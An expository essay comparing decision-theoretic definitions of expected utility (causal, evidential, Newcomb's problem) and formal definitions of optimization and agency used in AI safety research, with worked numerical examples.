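Howard Sobel's version starts from possible worlds. For each world $W$ and act $A$, an *imaging function* gives a probability distribution $W^A$ over worlds where the agent does $A$. It represents what might have happened in $W$ if the agent had done $A$, and how likely each possibility was. For example, if nobody tosses a coin in $W$, the image of $W$ on tossing it is half on a world where it lands heads and half on one where it lands tails. Averaging the images over all the worlds the agent considers possible gives probabilities $P^A$, and the expected utility is

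$$U(A) = \sum_W P^A(W)\,V(W).$$

This equals Lewis's formula if images are the chances that would have held and the agent has no information about the future except through the chances.

Lewis suggested that grouping together the worlds that have the same images would give his dependency hypotheses. One of two objections Rabinowicz raised in *Two Causal Decision Theories* (1982) was that these groups are too fine, because they cover how everything depends on the act, not only the things the agent cares about. Lewis agreed, but replied that he could have used the finer hypotheses throughout.

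The other objection was a proof that three assumptions are inconsistent:

- Every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis.
- Some images are spread over several worlds.
- Images are *centered*, meaning that if the agent does $A$ in a world, the image of that world on $A$ is the world itself.

The coin example shows why. In the world without a toss, the image on tossing is half heads and half tails. The first assumption requires a world with the same images where someone does toss the coin. If the coin lands heads there, then by centering that world's image on tossing is all heads, so the two worlds don't have the same images.

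Lewis rejected centering for images but kept a similar principle for counterfactuals, which says that if the agent actually does $A$, then "if the agent did $A$, $S$ would be the case" is true exactly when $S$ is. His theory is therefore consistent. But anyone who accepts centered images can't use them to supply Lewis's hypotheses. The half-and-half hypothesis would be incompatible with tossing the coin, so $V(AK)$ would be conditional on something impossible and therefore undefined. Sobel's formula still works, because it never conditions on the act. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, argues that Lewis's theory fails to give a recommendation in a broader class of cases than Rabinowicz recognized, and prefers Sobel's theory.

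The versions can also give different numbers if the agent has information about the future. Suppose someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a fair coin lands heads. A fortune-teller with an excellent record says the bet will win, so the person is 90% confident of heads if they bet. If they don't bet, nobody tosses the coin. Lewis's formula gives the bet a value of 90 − 60 = 30 cents. Sobel's formula gives 50 − 60 = −10 cents if images are ordinary chances. With centered images, the answer depends on how likely the person thinks they are to bet. If that probability is 1/2, the bet is worth 70 − 60 = 10 cents.

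Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, defends a theory with centered chances, but says that its practical recommendations differ little from those of the other theories except in "rather peculiar cases". James Joyce, who adopted Sobel's approach, had a more ordinary worry about Lewis's. He considered a child you never have, and said there is no such thing as the chance that it would have grown up to be a dentist. If so, Lewis's chance counterfactuals are sometimes unavailable too. Lewis had seen that the two approaches might differ here, but chose not to address the problem unless it arose.

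### Jeffrey's formula and news about the background

Jeffrey's *evidential* formula uses the ordinary probability of each state given the act. We can write it with Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which makes the comparison easy:

$$V(A) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\,V(AK).$$

This formula differs from Lewis's only in using $P(K \mid A)$ instead of $P(K)$. If doing $A$ would give the agent no news about which hypothesis is true, these probabilities are equal, and so are the two expected utilities. The definitions are equivalent under this condition, just as the updateful and updateless views are equivalent when observation is exact.

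In the student's case, the formulas agree if the choice between studying and partying is not evidence of what kind of student they are. Suppose instead that most people who go to parties before exams don't need to study. The student's overall probabilities are still 20%, 50% and 30%, but given that they go to the party, there is an 80% chance that they would pass either way. The evidential value of the party rises to 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9, while studying is worth at most 7. The causal values are still 3 for the party and 7 for studying. By the evidential formula, the student should go to the party, even though there is a 50% chance that they need to study and going would only be evidence that they don't.

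### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the most famous case in which the definitions disagree in 1969, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both.

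Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential values are

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000,$$

$$V(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

The causal formulas use the probability $q$ that the million is in the box. Your choice can't affect this now, so $q$ is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q$ and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + 1,000$.

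| Formula | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal, $q = 0.99$ | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Causal, $q = 0.5$ | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Causal, $q = 0.01$ | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. With these prizes, the evidential formula favors one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

Lewis thought that people who follow the evidential formula here "play the ostrich", because they give up a sure gain only to avoid bad news about something they can't change. The main argument for the evidential formula is that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually don't. Causal decision theorists reply that the setup rewards irrationality, and that someone who took one box and found a million in it would have left with more money by taking both.

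The causal formulas give this advice only if we read the counterfactuals in the right way. Suppose the predictor is perfect and you took both boxes. Gallow points out that many people can hear "if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would be rich" as true. On that *backtracking* reading, Gibbard and Harper's formula favors one box. Causal decision theorists exclude this reading by holding fixed everything that the choice doesn't causally influence. Their formulas therefore agree partly because they all rely on the same informal idea of influence.

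### The tickle defence

The *tickle defence*, due mainly to Eells (1982) and Jeffrey, is an attempt to show that a self-aware agent who uses the evidential formula would still choose as the causal formula recommends. Imagine a lesion that causes both a disease and a craving for cigarettes, in a world where smoking is harmless. Half of all people have the craving. Of these, 80% have the lesion and 90% smoke. Of the rest, 10% have the lesion and 10% smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, 73% of smokers have the lesion, against 17% of nonsmokers, so smoking appears to be evidence of the lesion. But someone who notices the craving already has an 80% chance of having the lesion, whether or not they smoke, so smoking gives them no further evidence of it.

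Most choices don't come with a noticeable craving, so Eells generalized the argument to the agent's beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) explains the generalized argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Some common cause must lead to both the prediction and the choice. Eells assumed that in a rational agent, this cause affects the choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make that choice seem best. If the agent knows these beliefs and desires ($T$), the choice adds no evidence about the common cause, so $P(K \mid AT) = P(K \mid T)$. This is the condition under which the two formulas agree, so the agent takes both boxes.

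Critics reject the premise that the agent's choice depends only on beliefs and desires that the agent knows. Lewis granted that the defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he wanted a decision theory to give good advice to partly rational agents too. Something other than beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act.

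The premise is hard to satisfy even for an ideal agent. Someone who knew all their beliefs and desires, and knew that they always followed the evidential formula, would know what they were going to do and could do otherwise only through some kind of slip. If the predictor can foresee slips, the act is still evidence about the box, and $P(K \mid AT)$ and $P(K \mid T)$ still differ.

Huttegger thinks the biggest gap is that Eells and Jeffrey didn't properly explain how deliberation produces the final beliefs and desires. Skyrms had shown that even if we grant their assumptions, their account of deliberation doesn't reliably reconcile the two theories. Huttegger changes one of those assumptions and gets a more modest result, that the theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out decisions. So the theories may be equivalent under certain conditions, but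 those conditions exclude many of the people who need advice. The equivalence also wouldn't help evidential decision theorists who think that taking one box is right.

### One counterexample for the whole causal family

Causal decision theorists worked to minimize the differences between their formulas, and they all wanted a theory that favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right about rational choice. Because the formulas agree, they also share counterexamples.

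One candidate comes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is considering shooting a dictator. A lesion she probably doesn't have makes people want to kill but gives them bad aim. Suppose she is 90% confident that she would hit the dictator if she shot, but would be only 20% confident if she learned that she was going to shoot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. By the causal formulas, shooting is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot, and that she should use the counterfactual's probability given her choice, $P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S \mid A)$. Shooting is then worth 2 − 8 = −6.

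Egan also thinks that it is right to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but his proposal doesn't allow this. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses a result that Gibbard and Harper had already proved. If the agent does $A$, then $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S$ is true exactly when $S$ is, so

$$P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S \mid A) = P(S \mid A).$$

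Egan's formula, which looked like a compromise between the two theories, is therefore equivalent to Jeffrey's and favors taking one box. Fusco extends the result to Lewis's counterfactuals about chances.

### Two kinds of expected utility

In response to Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper distinguished Jeffrey's quantity, which they called *value*, from their own, which they called *utility*. Value measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and utility measures how well the act would achieve the agent's goals. "How good would it be to do this?" can mean either, and the difference rarely matters when acts give no evidence about things they can't affect. The causal definitions, by contrast, differ from one another mostly in how they describe what an act would bring about when it isn't clear what would have happened, or even what the chances would have been.

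There are therefore two concepts of expected utility, but distinguishing them doesn't settle the argument about Newcomb's problem. Both sides can calculate both quantities and agree on all the numbers in the table. They still disagree about which quantity a rational person should maximize.

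## Do the definitions of optimization agree?

The main definitions of optimization disagree even about a ball rolling downhill. Loosely, a process optimizes if it steers the world into a small set of outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. AI safety researchers want an exact definition because they expect much of the danger from powerful AI systems to come from this kind of steering. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, says there is no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. One of three well-known proposals is provably equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but no two of the three are equivalent unless we add strong assumptions.

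### Improbability in bits

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The score of an outcome $x$ is

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P(Y \succeq x),$$

where $Y$ is a random outcome from the baseline and $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". If all outcomes are equally likely, this probability is the share of outcomes at least as good as $x$. The second best of eight outcomes therefore scores $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits.

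Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work. A reader objected that we should instead compare how likely the outcome is with an optimizer and without one. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1/1,024.

We can also score an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does. However, no outcome scores below zero, so even an action that changes nothing has a positive average, which is about 1.44 bits when there are many equally likely outcomes.

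Yudkowsky adds a condition for calling something an optimizer: there must be no better explanation that doesn't involve optimization. We can explain a coin that always lands heads, for example, without saying it wants to. Whether something meets this condition depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind could predict a person's movements as it would a machine's, without needing to mention the person's goals.

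### A small target and a wide basin

Alex Flint, whose definitions of knowledge appeared earlier, proposed a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An *optimizing system* tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. If $B$ is the basin, $T$ the target set and $\tau^t(s)$ the state that the system reaches from $s$ after time $t$, we can write the core of this as

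$$\tau^t(s) \in T \quad \text{for every } s \in B \text{ and all large enough } t,$$

with $T$ much smaller than $B$.

One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges to the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

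Flint doesn't divide the system into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers from losing a branch, but no part of the tree optimizes the rest. Yudkowsky's measure scores outcomes, whereas Flint's definition classifies whole systems by how they behave over time. To compare the two, we have to apply them to the same cases.

### Four cases with the same score

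In each case below, suppose the outcome described is the one we like best. Each outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if we ignore the mechanism that produced it.

- Someone draws the only winning ticket from a drum of 1,024.
- A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, which is one of 1,024 equal patches of ground.
- A capped bottle holds ten water molecules. If nothing kept them in, each would have a 50% chance of being inside.
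- A thermostat keeps a house at 20°C on two days. Without it, each of 32 temperatures would be equally likely on each day.

| Case | Bits, ignoring the mechanism | Bits, with the mechanism in the baseline | Optimizing system under Flint's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | 10 | 10 | No |
| Ball in valley | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Capped bottle | 10 | 0 | No |
| Thermostat | 10 | 0 | Yes |

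If we put the winning ticket back and draw again, we'll almost certainly get a different one, so the draw has no tendency to produce a win. The ball and the house recover from a disturbance. Flint excludes the bottle because the water starts and ends in the same set of configurations, and because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

No cutoff in either column of scores would reproduce Flint's yes-or-no verdicts. The bottle's score is especially strange under the first baseline, where a half-liter bottle of real water would score about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ bits. Daniel Filan used bottle caps in 2018 as a counterexample to definitions that would call them optimizers, and they are still on Dovetail's list of hard cases.

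Including the mechanism in the baseline corrects the result for the bottle but gives the thermostat a score of zero. As a reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained, it also suggests that an algorithm stops optimizing once we know where it will end up. Another reader replied that the baseline should describe a world without the optimizer, regardless of what we know. But to build that baseline, we have to remove only the optimizer, so we must already know which part of the world it is.

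### Disputes about Flint's definition

A reader noticed that Flint's essay contains three definitions of an optimizing system that are close but not equivalent. Two require a "small" set of target configurations, while the third requires only that the basin be larger than the target. A system with a million possible states that always leaves one of them and never returns meets the third definition but not the other two. One version also requires the system to be physically closed, which rules out a house with an electricity supply.

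The same reader objected that Flint excludes the bottle partly by choosing a basin equal to the target. Suppose the cap lets molecules in but not out. (It would need a power source to avoid violating the second law of thermodynamics.) If the basin includes only water already in the bottle, the bottle is not an optimizing system. If the basin also includes water elsewhere in the room, the same physical bottle is an optimizing system. The reader proposed starting with a basin larger than the target and using the system's behavior to determine whether it optimizes. By that test, a bottle with an ordinary cap is still not an optimizing system.

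Whether a system counts as optimizing also depends on the choice of target. Flint says a satellite is not an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system looping through target states. The reader added that if the target is a pile of scorched debris on the ground, atmospheric drag makes a low satellite an optimizing system. A satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit is an optimizing system with that orbit as its target.

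The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that Flint's definition is essentially the standard notion of an *attractor*, a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges the connection. Kosoy also considers the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that remains in the basin after a push will still move toward the target. This holds for a single push, but repeated pushes could keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the valley.

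Kosoy's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning, which she thinks separates agents from other optimizers. A spreading bacterial infection and a planet that keeps getting warmer would both count as optimization, although they need very different solutions than dangerous AI does. This is a serious problem if the definition is meant to pick out dangerous AI, but it's less clear that the definition is wrong if it's only meant to describe optimization. Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting special case.

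Another reader pointed out that a program can optimize without gradually improving an estimate. For example, it could find the minimum of a function by solving an equation. Overwriting a variable halfway through would ruin the answer, so the program isn't robust in the way Flint's square root program is. Yudkowsky's measure still applies because it depends only on the outcome.

### Utility as description length

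In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed that optimizing a system means making its state easier to describe in a particular code, and he proved that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The derivation has four steps. We use powers of 2 so that description lengths are in bits.

1. Take a finite set of world states and a utility function $u$. Multiplying utilities by a positive constant $\alpha$ doesn't change any choice.
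2. Turn the utilities into a probability distribution, which Wentworth calls a model:

$$P_2(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}.$$

3. The most efficient code for a distribution gives likelier states shorter descriptions, with $-\log_2 P_2(x)$ bits for state $x$. Here that is $\log_2 Z - \alpha u(x)$.
4. Average this over the distribution $P_a$ that results from action $a$:

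$$E_a[\text{length}] = \log_2 Z - \alpha\,E_a[u].$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every action, the action with the shortest average description also has the highest expected utility. Conversely, given a model that assigns every state a positive probability, we can use $\log_2 P_2(x)$ as the utility function.

For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and $\alpha$ is 1. Then $Z = 1 + 8 + 16 = 25$, and the outcomes' descriptions are about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit.

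The theorem shows that "maximize expected utility" and "minimize average description length" rank actions in the same order. It doesn't identify which physical systems do either. It also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because we can calculate $P_a$ causally or evidentially. Wentworth explained that the model describes what the process pushes the world toward, not what the optimizer believes, so it doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind.

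Wentworth also splits the average length into two parts:

$$E_a[\text{length}] = H(P_a) + D(P_a \,\|\, P_2).$$

The first part is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first section, which here measures how far the outcome distribution is from the model. The second part can misleadingly suggest that a utility maximizer tries to make the world look like the model. In the example, matching the model exactly makes the divergence 0 but leaves 1.12 bits of entropy, so the total is 1.12 bits. Making the best outcome certain brings the total down to 0.64 bits, even though a world with one certain outcome doesn't look much like the model.

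Wentworth solves this by adding variables to the description. If an action replaces a die roll with a coin toss, we can describe both the roll and the toss regardless of which one matters. The total entropy can then be the same for every action, so only the divergence is left to minimize.

The proof also needs $Z$ to be finite. If every extra paperclip adds one unit of utility and there is no limit on paperclips, $Z$ is infinite. Wentworth replied that we can still say how many more bits one state needs than another.

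### Two kinds of bits

Yudkowsky and Wentworth both measure optimization in bits, but their measures can rank actions differently. Suppose that by default the three outcomes above are equally likely. A safe action gives the middle outcome for certain, and a gamble gives the best or the worst with equal probability.

| Measure | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Average description length | 1.64 bits | 2.64 bits |
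| Yudkowsky's average score | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits |

The safe action is better by Wentworth's measure, but the gamble scores higher on Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it isn't affected by how close the middle one is to the best.

However, the measures rank actions in the same order if every action leads to one outcome with certainty and every outcome has positive baseline probability. In that case, a better outcome has a higher utility, and the baseline is less likely to produce an outcome at least as good.

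Even then, the two measures can give different amounts of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that doubling all utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the bits that Wentworth's measure assigns to an improvement. Yudkowsky's score doesn't change. So Wentworth's theorem is exact, but it doesn't give a standard unit of optimization.

An exchange in the comments on Wentworth's post has this problem. A reader imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and someone who likes three quarters of its possible states. Confining the world to those states shortens the description by only about 0.42 bits, to 99.58, however much the person cares. Wentworth replied that this is a feature, because satisfying such easy preferences takes very little optimization. But the 0.42 bits are Yudkowsky's score. In Wentworth's formula, moving from a disliked state with utility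 0 to a liked one with utility 1 saves $\alpha$ bits, and $\alpha$ can be any positive number.

### Newer measures

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a constant like $\alpha$ a different role. It models a *Boltzmann optimizer*, which starts with a probability distribution and shifts probability toward states with higher values. In the usual Boltzmann form, with value function $f$ and "optimizing power" $\beta$, this is

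$$P_\beta(x) \propto P_0(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}.$$

At zero power, the distribution does not change. In an example with four states and a power of 10, only the best state gains probability. The paper uses this model to show that even strong guarantees of alignment allow value functions that are catastrophic to optimize.

If the starting distribution is uniform, this formula has the same form as Wentworth's model, except that it describes what actually happens. The formula also gives another conditional equivalence. As $\beta$ rises, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with $f$, which is positive for anything that rises with $f$, including Yudkowsky's score. So if $f$ and the starting distribution are fixed, optimizing power, expected value and Yudkowsky's average score all rank Boltzmann optimizers in the same order. The sizes still differ, since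 with four equally likely starting states, Yudkowsky's average never exceeds 2 bits, while $\beta$ has no limit.

Dovetail's *Optimization* lists several measures of optimization strength instead of choosing one: how far a system moves up an ordering, for how long, how many bits that represents, robustness, how easily we can give the system a new target, and expected utility. The group uses "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, so the phrase now has at least three meanings.

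An ordering alone may not be enough to score a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that, without numbers, we can only pick out a moment by its rank, such as the worst. We couldn't say that a thermostat did better over a month because its many good days outweighed a few slightly cold ones.

*Robust Constraint* combines Flint's emphasis on robustness with a graded score. It requires the state after some time $t$ to reach at least a given level of optimization for every constraint in a specified set, not just on average. If the only levels are "in the target" and "not in the target", this is close to Flint's definition. If the level is Yudkowsky's score, a lucky draw no longer passes, because it would have to succeed for every constraint in the set.

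### Assumptions that would make all three agree

We can use this idea to connect the three definitions. Let $B$ be a finite basin, $T$ a smaller target set inside it, and $t$ a time. Assume a system never leaves $B$, the baseline makes every state in $B$ equally likely, and all states in $T$ are equally good and all others equally bad. Then the following conditions are equivalent.

- In Flint's terms, the system is in $T$ at time $t$ whatever state in $B$ it starts from.
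- In Yudkowsky's terms, it scores $\log_2(|B|/|T|)$ bits from every start, since a state outside $T$ scores 0.
- In Wentworth's terms, its average description length from every start stays bounded as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

The last condition works because, as $\alpha$ grows, describing a state in $T$ takes about $\log_2|T|$ bits, while the description of any other state becomes arbitrarily long. Describing a state under the uniform baseline takes $\log_2|B|$ bits, so the saving also approaches $\log_2(|B|/|T|)$, which is 10 bits for the ball. The lottery draw fails, and so does the ordinary bottle if $B$ includes water outside it.

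These assumptions leave out near misses and any chance of failure, although expected utility exists mainly to handle degrees of success and risk. We also need a finite time horizon, because in many physical systems every trajectory eventually spreads out over the whole space of possible states. Dovetail concludes that optimization in such systems may be temporary, and Flint suggests a time limit for a similar reason. The theorem also gives no rule for choosing $T$, so we could always pick whatever states the system happens to reach as the target.

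The hardest assumption to justify is about what counts as a state. In classical mechanics, a closed system can't move from a large set of exact microscopic states into a smaller one. The ball comes to rest because its energy turns into heat, which leaves fewer positions for the ball but more possible arrangements for the atoms around it. If we count every arrangement, the states with the ball at the bottom are the larger set. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system because nearly all of its configurations are close to maximum entropy, but counting states the same way would rule out the ball as an optimizing system.

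*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, by Daniel C and Aram Ebtekar, addresses this by dividing the world into the agent, the part it optimizes, and the rest of the environment. The agent can reduce the entropy of the part it optimizes by, for example, dumping waste heat into the rest. Yudkowsky similarly counts only the entropy of things the agent cares about. Either approach would give the theorem a suitable set of states, but both rely on an agent, and Flint's definition was meant to work without one.

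## Do the definitions of agency agree?

Two of the best-known formal definitions of agency classify a thermostat differently, and neither implies the other. Informally, an agent is something that acts on the world in pursuit of goals, although a working paper by Peter Railton and colleagues (2026) distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency. *Behavioral* definitions call a system an agent if goals predict what it does. *Mechanistic* definitions require certain parts inside the system, such as a stored goal, a model of the world, and a process that searches for ways to reach the goal. A few theorems derive something about a system's structure from its behavior, but they are one-way implications.

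### Same behavior, different machinery

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the division with finite automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has one possible next state for each symbol it reads, while a nondeterministic one can have several and accepts a string if any sequence of possible states ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so we can't tell which kind a machine is just from which strings it accepts.

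Suppose a machine must accept the strings of zeros and ones whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 11 states, by guessing that some 1 is the tenth from the end and then counting. A deterministic automaton must track the last ten symbols, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. In the essay's terminology, the larger machine is *mechanistically* deterministic, but it is *behaviorally* nondeterministic if a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of its answers.

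The essay's other example is a maze-solving program that might use either systematic search or a good set of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that the two versions would behave the same only in the mazes we happened to test. The commenter thought the internal difference wouldn't matter if they behaved the same in every maze.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a given utility function $U$, we first find, for every achievable level of expected utility, the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Call this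 set of policies $\Pi_U$. The score of the system's actual policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of them predicts its decision $D$ than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{situation}) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right],$$

where $|D|$ is the number of options. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms.

Suppose some cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts this behavior also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is $0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx -0.72$ bits, compared with −1 bit for random guessing, so the mouse scores about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores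 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, although we could give such cases a negative sign.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and that it is 0 for any goal the system can't affect. If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. In a small simulated world with a cliff, optimal policies scored lower on the true goal when it was easier to reach. This makes sense if the score measures evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuing it.

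### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gives a $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ chance of cheese, and going left gives 30%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going left would be better. A mouse that found out about the change and switched sides would be an agent.

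To formalize this, Kenton and colleagues start with a causal graph of the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. They give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanism of its position is the slipperiness of the ice. They then experiment by changing one mechanism at a time to see whether the decision rule changes in response.

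- If the response disappears when the choice no longer affects anything, the mouse was responding because of the consequences, so the choice is a decision.
- If the mouse responds to a variable's mechanism even when that variable has no further effects, it values the variable for its own sake. The cheese passes this test. Position fails, because a mouse whose position didn't affect its chance of cheese would have no reason to respond to the slipperiness of the ice.

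Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. Three are technical: agents break ties in a fixed way, experimenters can set mechanisms freely, and each agent's decisions are suitably connected to its goals. The other two are stronger: every agent responds optimally to every change, and only agents' decisions may adapt because of their consequences. The last assumption is nearly the same as the definition, so the theorem shows that the procedure works if the definition is right, but isn't evidence that the definition is right.

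They also prove that, under these assumptions and one more, diagrams that mark the agents and diagrams that mark the mechanisms can be translated into each other without loss. This conditional equivalence is between two notations for the same account of agency, not between rival definitions.

### A thermostat and some very slippery ice

MacDermott and colleagues compare their measure with *Discovering Agents* in detail, but they don't prove a theorem relating the two. An equivalence theorem would need extra assumptions, because a system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

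| System | MEG | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always goes toward the cheese and relearns if the ice changes | 1 bit | Yes |
| Thermostat that turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm | 1 bit | No |
| The same mouse on ice that sends it left or right at random | 0 | Yes |
| Device that always chooses at random | 0 | No |

If the room is equally likely to be cold or warm and the goal is a comfortable temperature, the thermostat gets the highest possible score. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent on the causal definition. On the very slippery ice, the mouse's choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, so its score is 0. It is still an agent on the causal definition, because it would head for the cheese if someone put sand on the ice.

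Both verdicts depend on how we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its designers* as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They also count the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the trained policy, which no longer changes. MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition doesn't specify which variables are mechanisms. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent if we label some variables as mechanisms and none if we leave those variables out. Yet the two models are essentially the same, and they have the same MEG.

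MEG's weakness is that it covers only the situations that actually arise. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring it under interventions may help, and a simple case supports this. A mouse is placed, with equal probability, on normal ground or on ground that reverses every move, and it can see which. A mouse that adapts always gets the cheese and scores 1 bit, while one that always moves as if on normal ground gets it half the time and scores 0. With these situations included, the two definitions agree about both mice. A general theorem would have to specify which interventions to include and how the system finds out about them.

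### Optimization plus learning

Vanessa Kosoy's objection to *The ground of optimization* suggests a third definition, in which agency is optimization plus learning. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) similarly argues that agency requires control and that systems acquire control by learning.

This is close to the causal definition, since the mouse can find out by trial and error that the ice has changed. But a thermostat that kept a record of the weather would optimize and, in a sense, learn, without adapting. We can exclude it by requiring that the learning improve the optimization. It's harder to say when the learning has to happen. A chess program that trained for a month and then stopped changing has acquired its control by learning, as Räz's argument requires, but it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the rules. If the learning has to continue, the program isn't an agent.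 If past learning is enough, this definition and the causal one classify most trained AI systems differently, unless we count training as part of the system.

Kapelko (2026) proposes a more distant rival in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defining agency as a balance between curiosity and control over future states. Kapelko concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds" and doesn't prove it equivalent to any other.

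### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse example.

In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks just like the best way to pursue cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say this makes the definition too permissive. But the MEG formula gives every behavior a score of 0 here, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that 0 is also the maximum in this case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the definition, because a score of 0 means that none of them is directed toward the cheese at all. The same answer applies to their example of a stone that wants cheese but can't move.

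In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is again 0. If our model also includes a variable for which way the mouse went, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of going left. The result depends on our choice of variables, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation.

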